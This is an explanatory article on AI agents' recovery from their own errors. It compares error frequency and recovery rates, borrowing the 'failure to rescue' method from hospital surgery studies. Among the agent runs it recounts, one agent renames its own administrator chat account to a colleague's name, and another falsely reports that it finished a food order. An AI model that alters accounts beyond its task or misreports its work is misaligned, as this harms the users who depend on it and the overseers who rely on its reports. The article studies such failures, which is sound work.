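# How AI agents recover from their own errors, and why recovery should be trained, tested and overseen separately from error avoidance

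## What does it mean for an agent to recover from its own error?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It uses a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating this until it stops or runs out of budget. Agents now edit code, fill in web forms, send messages and move money, so the effects of a mistake can last long after the step that caused them. Error recovery is what an agent does after it makes a mistake, while error avoidance is making fewer mistakes in the first place. In principle, an agent could be good at one and poor at the other.

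Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, retell a run in which the agent never recovered. In a test set in a simulated software company, the agent, built on Amazon's Nova Pro model, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the chat as an administrator. Its second browser action opened the user administration page, and seven actions later it had renamed its own account "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people of that name. After guessing at two web addresses and running two web searches without success, it opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply. The run ended after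 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

Nova Pro dates from 2024, so the run is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026, but newer agents still fail in this way. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) describes a run by Kimi-K3, a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for a user who wanted his usual order from a salad chain. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, kept building on that mistake, and at step 43 falsely reported that it had finished.

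### Errors, failures and inserted faults

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last (papers also say trajectory, trace or rollout). An *error* is a wrong step, or the wrong state that the step leaves behind. A *failure* is a run that ends without meeting the task's requirements. The distinction between error and failure comes from the engineering field of dependable computing. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, defining an error as an incorrect state that *may* lead to failure. Recovery is possible because an error does not have to lead to failure. In the chat run, the errors were the new name on the account, the message to the wrong person and the belief that Alex had received the question. The failure was the missing repository and server. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and these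 two, the renaming and the message, caused the harm.

The renaming was the agent's *own error*, a bad decision made with working tools and no outside tampering. Much of the research on recovery instead studies *inserted faults*, which testers deliberately place in the environment or in the agent's history. In an example from *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), an agent renews a subscription. The payment service charges the customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent receives only a timeout. If it simply sends the request again, the customer pays twice. Here the problem starts in the network, and the testers observe how the agent responds to it.

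Inserted faults are convenient because the tester knows exactly where they are, whereas an agent's own error has to be found in the record of a run. The types of error also differ, at least in desktop work. When Hu and colleagues annotated 619 failed runs by six agents, planning and perception mistakes, such as using records from the wrong year or ordering a misread quantity, accounted for 57.3% of root causes. In GUI-Reflection, an earlier training set with injected errors, execution errors such as invalid clicks made up 71.2%. An agent that copes well with a bad click may cope badly with a bad plan, so applying a result about one type of error to the other requires some care.

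### The steps of recovery

To recover fully, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, fix it, check that the fix works, tell the user, and finish the task.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which the agent does most of this correctly. The agent, running on the model GLM-5.2, had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid. It wrote a full proof, but the compiler rejected line 13. The agent traced the rejection to a hypothesis it had applied in the wrong direction, rewrote that part, and compiled again. The proof passed, and the agent confirmed that the output file existed and stopped. It had little to tell the user because the error had never left the working file.

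In that run, the agent relied mostly or entirely on the compiler to detect the error. The chat agent had no such help, but the directory showed a duplicate name, and the top of the conversation showed that the message was going to Mike Chen. The agent used neither piece of evidence, and none of the later steps in recovery took place.

If the agent had noticed that it was getting no reply, the most obvious explanation would have been that it had written to the wrong recipient. Had it looked no further, it would have gone back to the directory to look for Alex Turner, found two accounts with that name, and might well have written to itself. Finding the cause therefore deserves its own step. Hu and colleagues define the root cause of a failed run as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task was still solvable. Wang and colleagues trace the failure of the chat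 run to the agent's decision to rename an account when searching the directory would have been enough. That choice of origin is debatable, because the agent could have written to the real Alex at any of those 81 turns, but the renaming had to be corrected either way.

To repair the error, the agent only had to change the name back on the same page and send Mike Chen a line of explanation. It had to do this in the chat system because, as Wang and colleagues point out, restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would not have changed the account. To check the repair, the agent would have had to reopen the directory and see only one Alex Turner. It should then have told the user that it had altered a company account, even if only for a few minutes, because other people may have acted on the directory in the meantime. Only after that should it have moved on to the repository.

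Researchers can't directly observe whether an agent has noticed an error, so they infer it from behaviour. Duan and colleagues mark recognition at the first step where the agent either explicitly acknowledges the error or does something clearly aimed at addressing it. Of 725 errors that agents repaired in their data, 172 had no such step. In their example, a shopping agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already has the information it needs to choose, then picks the right product without mentioning the wasted steps. The agent never diagnosed the error. Noticing is the usual and most reliable way to begin recovering, but some errors go away as the agent continues its task.

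An agent can also fix an error without finishing the task. *Correction* means undoing the specific wrong effect, whether or not the task then gets done. *Complete recovery* means correcting the error and finishing the task, with nothing else damaged and, where there is a user, the user told. Duan and colleagues count correction as recovery. In one of their web runs, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of a flight-search field, typed "SEA" into it, recognised the problem a step later, and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. Returning to the site counts as the recovery, regardless of whether the search succeeded.

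If the chat agent had restored the account and reported that it could not reach Alex, it would have corrected its error without finishing the task, and most employers would have preferred that to what happened. If one of its guessed addresses had worked, it would have copied the repository, started the server and met the stated goal, but left a false name in the company directory. *SecondChance* (2026), a test set built from errors that agents made in their own task attempts, would distinguish these outcomes because it has separate scores for correction, side effects and telling the user.

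### Trying again, and rechecking an answer

Running the task again from the start often works, but it is little evidence of recovery because the new run may avoid the error by luck. An experiment in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) measured the effect of chance. The researchers rolled each run that their checks had flagged back to a checkpoint and let the agent continue without any repair, and 16% of these runs still came out right. They credit a repair method only with what it achieves above that 16%, which seems right.

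Starting over also assumes that the environment has been reset. Testers can reset a simulated company, but in a real one the second attempt would begin with two Alex Turners in the directory, and the agent would not remember why. *AgentTether* (2026) draws a similar distinction between repairing a live run and repairing code. Code is a fixed text, and a test can show whether the fix works. A live run may have no such test, the error may have occurred much earlier in the run, and its effects on outside systems may be hard to undo.

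*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models asked to reconsider their answers without outside feedback often failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse. The same year, Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a note on what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads it before trying again.

When a model rechecks its answer to a text question, it only has to replace the text to fix an error. An agent in the middle of a run has more to fix, but it can also gather more evidence by opening the directory or running the compiler.

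### Two factors behind one score

How many errors survive to the end of a run depends on how many the agent makes and on what share of them it repairs:

unrepaired errors per run = errors per run × (1 − recovery rate)

or, in symbols, u = e × (1 − r). The recovery rate r is the one Duan and colleagues use, R / (R + N), where R is the number of errors the agent repaired and N the number it did not. The errors per run, e, are R + N divided by the number of runs. Multiply e by 1 − r and what remains is N divided by the number of runs, so the identity holds for any set of runs by arithmetic alone. It makes no claim about causes.

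Two agents can leave the same number of errors unrepaired and still need different help. Suppose one agent makes four errors per run and repairs 75% of them, while another makes 1.25 and repairs 20%. Both leave one unrepaired error per run. Preventing one typical error per run would reduce the first agent's unrepaired errors by only 0.25, because it would have repaired most of those errors anyway, but would reduce the second agent's by 0.8. Raising the repair rate by ten percentage points would prevent 0.4 unrepaired errors per run for the first agent and 0.125 for the second.

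The same runs can give different numbers under different counting rules. Duan and colleagues treat several failed attempts to fix one error as a single event, start a new event if the error returns after a successful repair, and count an error as unrepaired if it is still there when the record ends. The identity also gives every error equal weight, so a typo in a search box counts as much as a renamed account. The two factors can also affect each other. If an agent learns to avoid easy errors, it is left with the hard ones, and its recovery rate may fall even though it is no worse at repair.

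Most tests of agents report neither factor. They report the share of runs that end in success, and Sah and colleagues object that such a score runs together an agent's competence at the task and its ability to recover. Luo and colleagues show how much can disappear this way. They took ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three runs per task. In each run they located the first complete solution, rebuilt the state of the machine at that moment, and graded it with the official test. They could then split the final score:

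final accuracy = initial accuracy + wrong solutions made right − right solutions made wrong

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 both finished at 78.65%, but their first complete solutions were right 49.24% and 44.79% of the time, respectively. The contrast is larger between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which finished at 77.53% and 77.15%. Opus started from 49.24% and DeepSeek from 40.61%, so Opus gained about 28 points after its first complete solution and DeepSeek about 37. These figures are only a rough stand-in for e and r, because they miss every slip that an agent fixed before it had a complete solution, and the starting figures leave out the roughly 2% of runs whose state the researchers could not rebuild. They still show that agents with the same score can differ in how much of it came from later repair.

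The idea of measuring error avoidance and recovery separately comes from surgery. Researchers found that hospitals with high and low death rates had similar complication rates but differed widely in how often patients died after a complication. The analogy to agents has not yet been tested.

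## What did the hospital studies find?

The term *failure to rescue* comes from a study of two routine operations. Silber, Williams and colleagues (1992), in *Hospital and patient characteristics associated with death after surgery*, looked at 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, who had planned surgery on the gallbladder or the prostate. They calculated three rates:

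- death rate = deaths ÷ all patients
- complication rate = patients with a complication ÷ all patients
- failure-to-rescue rate = deaths among patients with a complication ÷ patients with a complication

A *complication* is a new medical problem after surgery, such as pneumonia or bleeding. Silber and colleagues examined which patient and hospital characteristics were associated with the rates of complications, death after a complication, and death overall. Complication rates were associated mainly with patient characteristics. Death rates after a complication were linked more to the hospital and less to how ill patients were on arrival. The overall death rate reflected both patient and hospital characteristics. This suggests that hospitals have limited influence over whether patients develop complications such as pneumonia, but more influence over whether they survive them.

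*The Perioperative Surgical Home* (Vetter, Goeddel and colleagues, 2013) recounts that in 2001 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, named failure to rescue as a key area for improving patient safety. Safety programmes still put most of their effort into preventing complications, for example with surgical checklists. In 2009, one team published two studies suggesting that the main difference between good and bad hospitals was not how well they prevented complications.

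### The two studies of 2009

*Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2009) used an American College of Surgeons registry to study 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery at more than 150 hospitals between 2005 and 2007. According to NEJM Clinician, the study included only operations with a death rate above 1%. The registry's list of major complications includes pneumonia, kidney failure, stroke, septic shock and bleeding that needs a transfusion.

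Hospitals treat different patients, so the team first adjusted for risk. The usual method is to use factors such as age, other illnesses and the urgency of the operation to estimate each patient's chance of dying, then add up those chances to get each hospital's expected deaths. The hospital's adjusted rate is the overall death rate multiplied by the ratio of its actual to expected deaths. The team ranked the hospitals by adjusted rate, divided them into five groups, and compared the groups.

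Death rates ranged from 3.5% in the best fifth of hospitals to 6.9% in the worst fifth. Major complications were about as common in both groups (16.2% of patients in the best fifth and 18.2% in the worst), and complications of any kind were slightly less common in the worst fifth (24.6%, against 26.9% in the best). But among patients who had a major complication, 12.5% died in the best fifth and 21.4% in the worst.

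The same three researchers repeated the analysis on all Medicare patients who had one of six major operations on the pancreas, oesophagus, aorta or heart in 2005 and 2006. Death rates were 8.0% in the worst fifth of hospitals and 3.0% in the best fifth. Complication rates differed less between the two groups (36.4% and 32.7%) than failure-to-rescue rates did (16.7% and 6.8%). The pattern held for individual operations and specific complications.

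### How much of the gap comes from rescue?

In the worst Medicare hospitals, 36.4% of patients had a complication and 16.7% of those patients died, which is about 6.1% of all patients. In the best hospitals, 32.7% had a complication and 6.8% of those patients died, or about 2.2% of all patients. If the worst hospitals had the best hospitals' complication rate but kept their own rescue rate, their 6.1% would fall only to 5.5%. If they had the best hospitals' rescue rate but kept their own complication rate, it would fall to 2.5%.

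These two savings do not add up to the whole gap, because the value of each improvement depends on whether the other has already happened. Logarithms get round the problem. The ratio between the two groups, 2.73, is the product of a complication ratio of 1.11 and a rescue ratio of 2.46. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 1.01 = 0.11 + 0.90, so rescue accounts for about 89% of the gap. In general, with c for the complication rate and f for the failure-to-rescue rate:

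share from rescue = ln(f₁ / f₂) ÷ [ln(c₁ / c₂) + ln(f₁ / f₂)]

where 1 marks the worse group and 2 the better. The product c × f has the same form as the identity for agents, u = e × (1 − r), with f in the place of 1 − r. For the registry study the formula gives 82%.

However, the formula covers only deaths that followed a recorded complication. Subtracting those from the Medicare death rates leaves 1.9% in the worst hospitals and 0.8% in the best, so deaths after a recorded complication account for about 3.9 of the 5 percentage points between them. In the registry study, deaths after a *major* complication account for only about 1.9 of 3.4 points. The rest of that gap came from patients who had only minor complications, no complications, or unrecorded ones. These figures are approximate because the published rates are risk-adjusted, but "nine tenths of the difference in deaths" would overstate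 both results.

### What ranking by mortality does to the comparison

A more serious problem with the method is that both studies sorted hospitals by deaths and then looked for what differed between the groups. Deaths are much rarer than complications, so chance affects them proportionally more, and which group a hospital fell into depended partly on luck.

Chance alone could produce a pattern very much like the Medicare result, even if every hospital were identical. Suppose each hospital operates on 200 patients, who each have a 35% chance of a complication. Patients with a complication have a 10% chance of dying, and nobody else dies. The average hospital would have 70 complications and 7 deaths, but roughly one in six would have ten or more deaths, and roughly one in six would have four or fewer. A hospital with ten deaths would typically have about 72 complications, for a complication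 rate of 36% and a failure-to-rescue rate of 14%. For a hospital with four deaths, the rates would be 34% and 6%. Under the formula, rescue would account for more than nine tenths of the gap in deaths between these two hospitals, even though they don't differ in quality.

The effect of luck on the real rankings depends on how many patients each hospital had. In the registry study, hospitals averaged fewer than 565 patients, and so fewer than 30 deaths at a death rate near 5%. By a rough calculation, if the ranking did not adjust for luck, luck alone would make the death rate in the worst fifth of hospitals about 1.7 times that in the best fifth. The observed ratio was 2.0. Grouping hospitals into fifths does not remove the effect of luck, because the unlucky hospitals end up in the same group.

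Other work on hospital rankings supports the same warning. In Respectful Insolence's *surgery past performance is no guarantee* (2008), a surgeon describes a study which found that hospitals with no deaths from certain operations over three years had death rates no different from other hospitals' in the following year. Physician's Weekly reported on a technique for removing statistical noise from such rankings, which reduced a sixfold variation in risk-adjusted mortality to less than twofold.

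The best way to avoid this problem is to rank hospitals by something other than deaths. *Hospital Volume and Failure to Rescue With High-risk Surgery*, a 2011 paper by the same team (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick), ranked them by how many stomach, oesophagus and pancreas removals they performed, so a few chance deaths could not put a hospital in the low-volume group. It covered 37,865 Medicare patients having these operations for cancer. In the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals, 42.7% of patients had a major complication and 30.3% of those died. In the highest-volume fifth, the figures were 38.9% and 13.1%. Rescue accounts for 90% of the gap in death rates between the two groups. Because luck in the ranking cannot explain that gap, this is stronger evidence for the split than either of the 2009 studies.

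Researchers comparing hospitals by volume have found a similar pattern in other countries and for other operations. *Centre Versus Surgeon Volume in Pancreatic Surgery*, a review, cites a Dutch audit in which rates of major complications varied modestly between hospitals but rescue rates varied widely. It also cites a French analysis of 12,333 pancreas operations in which failure to rescue was 18.3% at low-volume hospitals and 11.9% at high-volume ones.

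### Where complication rates did differ

Overall complication rates were similar in the 2011 study, but the rates of some complications differed widely. Patients at the lowest-volume hospitals had respiratory failure (16.7% against 8.2%) and acute kidney failure about twice as often as those at the highest-volume hospitals, but they had fewer wound infections and less bleeding. For pancreas operations, the overall complication rate also differed, at 38.3% and 27.7%, which lowers the share of the difference in death rates due to rescue to about three quarters. *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions* summarises a Medicare analysis of almost 120,000 heart and aorta operations. In that analysis, low-volume hospitals had slightly more complications after aortic valve replacement and aneurysm repair, but volume was more strongly related to rescue.

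A small study of lung cancer surgery may have missed a real difference in complication rates. Grenda and colleagues, whose work The ASCO Post reported, chose 18 hospitals with low death rates from major cancer surgery and 25 with high ones, and collected data on 645 lung operations there. The ranking used data from 2005 and 2006 and the operations took place in 2006 and 2007, so luck in the ranking could still affect the part of the comparison where the periods overlapped. Failure to rescue was 25.9% at the high-mortality hospitals and 8.7% at the others. Complication rates were 23.3% and 15.6%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the rate was about 1.5 times as high at the high-mortality hospitals, and the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio, 0.99 to 3.21, only just included 1, the value for no difference. With 29 deaths in total, the study was too small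 to settle the matter. The high-mortality hospitals also had sicker patients and more emergencies, and the researchers could adjust for these differences only as far as their data allowed.

*Failure to rescue and pulmonary resection for lung cancer* (Farjah, Backhus and colleagues, 2015), a much larger study of 30,000 patients at 208 institutions, found that the complication gap in lung surgery was real. Complication rates were 42% at the hospitals with the highest mortality and 34% at those with the lowest, while failure-to-rescue rates were 6.8% and 1.7%. Rescue still accounts for most of the difference in mortality, though this study, too, ranked hospitals by mortality.

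In Japanese trauma care, complication rates and failure-to-rescue rates were both clearly higher at high-mortality hospitals. Abe, Komori and colleagues (2020), in *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, studied 184,214 injured patients who had survived their first 48 hours in hospital. Complication rates were 14.2% at high-mortality hospitals and 11.2% at low-mortality ones, and failure-to-rescue rates were 13.6% and 7.4%. Patients with no recorded complication also died more often at the high-mortality hospitals (3.6% against 1.9%). There were so many of these patients that they account for 1.4 of the 2.5 percentage points separating the hospitals' death rates. Some of them may have had complications that the hospital never entered in the registry. Even so, complication and failure-to-rescue rates alone leave much of the difference between these hospitals unexplained.

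The table applies the formula to the published rates from each study. The last column covers only deaths after a recorded complication.

| Study | Complication rate, worse / better group | Failure to rescue, worse / better group | Share from rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaferi and colleagues, surgical registry | 18.2% / 16.2% | 21.4% / 12.5% | 82% |
| Same team, six Medicare operations | 36.4% / 32.7% | 16.7% / 6.8% | 89% |
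| Ghaferi and colleagues, ranked by volume | 42.7% / 38.9% | 30.3% / 13.1% | 90% |
| Grenda and colleagues, lung surgery | 23.3% / 15.6% | 25.9% / 8.7% | 73% |
| Farjah and colleagues, lung surgery | 42% / 34% | 6.8% / 1.7% | 87% |
| Abe and colleagues, trauma | 14.2% / 11.2% | 13.6% / 7.4% | 72% |

### Studies that do not fit the pattern

Peacock, Yanni and colleagues (2021) studied 6,413 emergency operations in England in *Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation*. More than half of the patients had a complication, and 24.3% of those died. After adjustment, hospitals with low, medium and high mortality had similar failure-to-rescue rates. The researchers concluded that hospitals should concentrate on preventing complications.

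That may be good advice for such a dangerous operation, but the study provides little evidence about the split. The hospitals' adjusted death rates varied no more than they would by chance, so there was no real gap for either factor to explain. By the reasoning above, sorting hospitals by deaths should still have produced some rescue gap through luck alone. It isn't clear why it didn't, though the adjustment for hospital factors may have removed it.

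*Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2014) analysed 4.4 million planned surgical admissions to 82 public hospitals in New South Wales. It compared hospitals only with others of similar type and size, and ranked them separately on complications, rescue and deaths. Among the 14 largest referral hospitals, the worst fifth for complications had 1.8 times the complication rate of the best fifth, and the worst fifth for rescue had 2.3 times the rate of failed rescue. Among 22 major metropolitan and regional hospitals, complications varied more than rescue, by a factor of 5.3 compared with 2.5. Both rates therefore vary widely, even among similar hospitals. The figures cannot show which one drives deaths, because each ranking picks out different hospitals.

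*Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) provides the most recent national figures. Of 2.4 million surgical patients in Switzerland between 2019 and 2023, 41,506 had at least one of five serious complications, and 7,310 of those died. Among the 61 hospitals that had at least 100 patients with these complications, the odds of death, adjusted for patient risk, were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. A patient with an 18% risk of death at an average hospital would have a risk of about 11% at the best and 28% at the worst.

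Yet differences between hospitals accounted for only 3.4% of the total variation in who died. The two results are compatible because age and the type of complication affect one patient's chances far more than the choice of hospital does, but small differences between hospitals add up over thousands of patients. Schwappach and colleagues attribute 1,045 deaths over the five years, about 15% of the total, to worse-than-average hospitals. They did not compare complication rates, so their study supports the claim that hospitals differ in rescue but doesn't show whether they differ more in rescue than in prevention.

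### What makes some hospitals better at rescue?

Dimick and Ghaferi later studied this question in 1,945,802 Medicare patients who had high-risk operations between 2007 and 2010. Failure-to-rescue rates differed up to elevenfold between the highest- and lowest-mortality hospitals. Rates were lower at teaching hospitals and at hospitals with advanced technology, more nurses per patient or more than 20 intensive care beds. But the measured characteristics of hospitals and patients together explained only between 12% (for surgery on blocked leg arteries) and 57% (for removal of the oesophagus) of the variation between hospitals.

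The researchers suggest that culture and attitudes to safety may account for more. This is a reasonable guess by elimination, but the unexplained part also includes luck and anything the records missed about the patients. Evidence from Dutch colon cancer surgery at least supports the view that the type of hospital is a poor guide to failure to rescue. *Hospital Teaching Status and Patients' Outcomes After Colon Cancer Surgery* reports nine hospitals with failure-to-rescue rates significantly below the national average of 12.2%, including both general and teaching hospitals.

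The link between hospital size and rescue also varies by place. In New South Wales, large referral hospitals were worse at rescue than smaller ones, and in Switzerland the risk of death rose with surgical volume. Large Swiss hospitals received more transferred patients, who tend to be sicker, but excluding them hardly changed the hospitals' ranking. Schwappach and colleagues suggest that coordination may suffer in large organisations, or that their data did not fully capture how complex the cases were.

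### Using the method on agents

To apply the hospital method to agents, treat each agent as a hospital and each run as a patient. A run with at least one error corresponds to a patient with a complication, and a failed run to a death. The comparison then takes five steps:

1. Give every agent the same tasks, with several runs of each. Hospitals cannot share their patients, which is why their researchers need risk adjustment. Testers of agents can mostly avoid it.
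2. Fix the definition of an error in advance and mark errors in every run, including the successful ones.
3. Rank the agents on one half of the runs and calculate their rates on the other half, so that luck in the ranking does not carry over into the comparison.
4. For each group of agents, work out the share of runs with an error, the share of those runs that failed, and the share of error-free runs that failed.
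5. Split the gap with the logarithmic formula, and report separately any part of it that did not pass through a recorded error.

The resulting rate differs from the recovery rate of Duan and colleagues, which counts errors one by one. Under the hospital method, an agent that repairs four errors but fails because of a fifth counts as not having recovered, whereas Duan and colleagues would give it a recovery rate of 80%. A similar problem arises in surgery, where one patient can have several complications. *Effect of multiple complications on postop mortality rates* (Mathias, 2017) summarises a study of more than 266,000 patients at US veterans' hospitals. Most patients with complications had only one, but those with several accounted for 63.1% of the deaths. It is therefore worth recording the number of errors in each run as well as whether the agent recovered.

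Silber and colleagues found that complications depended mainly on the patients, which would help explain why hospitals often have similar complication rates. An agent's own errors come from its decisions, so even on identical tasks, error rates could differ far more between agents than complication rates do between hospitals.

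## Do agents, too, differ more in recovery than in how often they err?

On the evidence so far, agents do not differ more in recovery than in how often they err. They differ a lot in how well they recover, as hospitals do, but they also differ a lot in how often they make errors. Most of the hospital studies did not find large differences in error frequency. In the data set that best allows the comparison, error frequency accounts for more than half of the gap between the weakest agent and each of the other two. The strongest evidence that agents differ more in recovery compares successful runs with failed ones, whereas the hospital studies compare hospitals with each other.

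### Successful and failed coding runs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London, examined coding agents that work through a command line. It combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, with three scaffolds. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps its history and runs its actions. The researchers started with 3,843 completed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks with automatic tests, and kept the 89 tasks that allowed a comparison across all 21 combinations of model and scaffold. That left 1,794 usable runs, with 610 successes and 1,184 failures. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the full record and decided the final labels.

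In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and repaired it. Signs of trouble, such as an error message or a failing test, appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But the agent responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on whether the agent can recover, since errors are common in both successful and failed runs.

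This finding resembles the hospital result only superficially, because the researchers sorted runs by how they ended, whereas the hospital studies compared hospitals. The medical equivalent would be comparing patients who survived with patients who died, and finding that doctors had successfully treated the survivors' complications. That would be true in good and bad hospitals alike, so it could not explain why more patients die in one hospital than in another.

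Some of the contrast also follows from the definitions. Every failed run contains an error that the agent never repaired, because the researchers searched each one for the error that decided the outcome. They also counted responses only up to *lock-in*, the step after which they saw no successful repair. Successful runs have no lock-in, so a response at any step could count. In failed runs, the first visible sign of trouble often came after lock-in, so responses to it did not count. The 37% is therefore a low estimate of how often agents reacted to signs of trouble in failed runs.

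Among agents that search for sources and write up an answer, failed runs do contain more errors than successful ones. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that annotators found errors in 97.3% of failed runs but only 36.9% of successful ones. Errors made up 17.4% of the marked segments in failed runs and 6.3% in successful ones. One likely reason for the difference from coding is that a command line rejects bad commands immediately, so a coding agent can make many small errors and fix them easily, while a research agent that accepts an unsupported claim usually gets no error message. But this comparison also groups runs by outcome, and one early error can cause several later ones, so it does not show that agents fail because they err more often to begin with.

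The 21 coding systems passed between 19% and 45% of their tasks, but Zhao and colleagues did not report how often each system recovered.

### Three agents on the same tasks

Duan and colleagues did publish both factors for each agent, in a data set called ReInBench. For its main part, they collected runs on OSWorld-Verified, a test in which agents operate desktop programs and a browser with mouse and keyboard. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. Two newer models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labeled the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. Where the two models' labels differed, the researchers reviewed the whole run again and settled the labels together. They also specified, for each error, what the record had to show for that error to count as repaired.

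The first three columns of figures below come from Duan and colleagues, and the last two follow from them.

| Agent's model | Runs | Errors | Share repaired | Errors per run | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.79 | 0.31 |

Claude 3.7 left 1.05 errors unrepaired per run, about three times as many as Sonnet 4.5. Matching Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate alone would have cut this to 0.66, while matching its error frequency alone would have cut it to 0.55, so making fewer errors would have helped slightly more than repairing them better.

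The logarithmic formula from the hospital comparison gives the same answer. Written for errors per run (e) and the recovery rate (r), it is:

share from error frequency = ln(e₁ / e₂) ÷ [ln(e₁ / e₂) + ln((1 − r₁) / (1 − r₂))]

Error frequency accounts for about 58% of the difference between Claude 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 (0.648 ÷ (0.648 + 0.467)), and about 73% of the difference between Claude 3.7 and Kimi. Recovery accounts for the remaining 42% and 27%, compared with 72% to 90% in the hospital studies. The hospitals' complication rates differed by a factor of 1.1 to 1.5, while Claude 3.7 made 1.9 times as many errors per run as Sonnet 4.5 and 2.4 times as many as Kimi.

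The formula is not much use for the third pair, because Kimi made fewer errors than Sonnet 4.5 but repaired a smaller share of them, and the two differences nearly cancel out. The pair does show that the agent with the fewest errors is not necessarily the best at repairing them.

Duan and colleagues do not report these splits, which are calculated from published counts. They describe three models, all since overtaken by newer ones. By a rough calculation that treats errors as independent, the 58% could be above half by chance, so it does not show that error frequency mattered more than recovery for the Claude pair. The 73% is more reliable. But errors cluster within runs, so both figures are more uncertain than this calculation suggests.

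Missing runs could also have shifted the result. The researchers selected about 360 runs per agent but dropped those whose annotations were incomplete or inconsistent, which removed 56 runs for Claude 3.7, 21 for Sonnet 4.5 and 13 for Kimi. If every dropped run had been free of errors, the 58% would fall only to 54%. The dropped runs seem more likely to have been long and messy, in which case Claude 3.7 made errors more often than the table shows.

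The three agents did not all make their errors on the same tasks, and repair is easier on some tasks than on others. On tasks where all three made errors, the repair rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7, 64.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi. The gap between the Claude models stays at about 20 points, so easier repairs don't explain it. Kimi's lead over Claude 3.7 shrinks from 15 points to 9, which suggests that Kimi's overall rate was higher partly because some of its errors were on tasks where repair is easier.

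ReInBench also contains 273 web runs by an agent built on GPT-5, which repaired 66 of its 201 errors (32.8%). Those runs can't be added to the comparison because the tasks differed and the records had no screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence that a repair had worked.

### Repaired errors and finished tasks

The split counts all errors equally, but the completion results show that some matter more than others. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. About a fifth of the runs with no repairs succeeded, so some unrepaired errors did little harm. Agents also failed in 40% of the runs where they repaired every error. An agent can run out of steps or lack the ability to do the task at all.

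Repairing some errors was no better than repairing none, probably because the agents that repaired only some were having more trouble from the start. A run needs at least two errors to be partly repaired, while many of the runs with no repairs may have had just one. The 60.0% also doesn't measure how much repair raises the chance of success, because runs with a single simple error are easier both to repair fully and to finish.

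Duan and colleagues also asked whether repairing one error helps an agent repair the next. They paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run. The agent repaired the later error in 76.0% of 200 pairs when both errors were of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5% of 413 pairs when the types differed. They suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. In support of this, 79.4% of the later repairs of the same type took no more steps than the earlier ones.

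A simpler explanation is that some types of error are easy to repair. The researchers included a pair only if the agent had repaired the first error, which favours easy types, and these are easy to repair the second time too. The pairing also gives a few runs a lot of weight, because an agent that makes and repairs the same error six times contributes 15 pairs. An agent that had learned from its first repair might be expected not to make the same error again.

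A repeated slip counts as a new error each time, which affects comparisons between agents. An agent that keeps misclicking and correcting its misclicks will have a high error frequency and a high recovery rate, but the slips will have little effect on its work.

### Counting runs instead of errors

The hospital method, which counts runs with at least one error, could give recovery a much larger share of the gap.

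If 71% of the 610 successful coding runs contained an error and all 1,184 failed runs did, then about 90% of all runs contained one, and agents went on to complete the task in about 27% of those. When nearly every run contains an error, agents can't differ much in the share of runs with errors, so almost any gap between them will look like a difference in recovery.

The weakest and strongest of the 21 systems passed 19% and 45% of their tasks. If 71% of the successful runs in each contained a repaired error, then 94% of the weaker system's runs and 87% of the stronger system's had at least one error. By the formula, recovery would then account for about 79% of the gap in failures, much as in the hospitals. If those proportions were instead 90% for the weaker system and 50% for the stronger one, recovery's share would fall to 39%. Zhao and colleagues have released their annotated runs, so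 it should be possible to replace these guesses with real counts.

For agents that make several errors per run, counting errors works better than the hospital method. Suppose an agent goes from four errors per run to two and repairs the same share as before. It will finish more tasks, but nearly all its runs will still contain an error. The hospital method would show no improvement in error avoidance and a large one in recovery, even though the agent only got better at avoiding errors. This is less of a problem for hospitals, because most patients with complications have only one.

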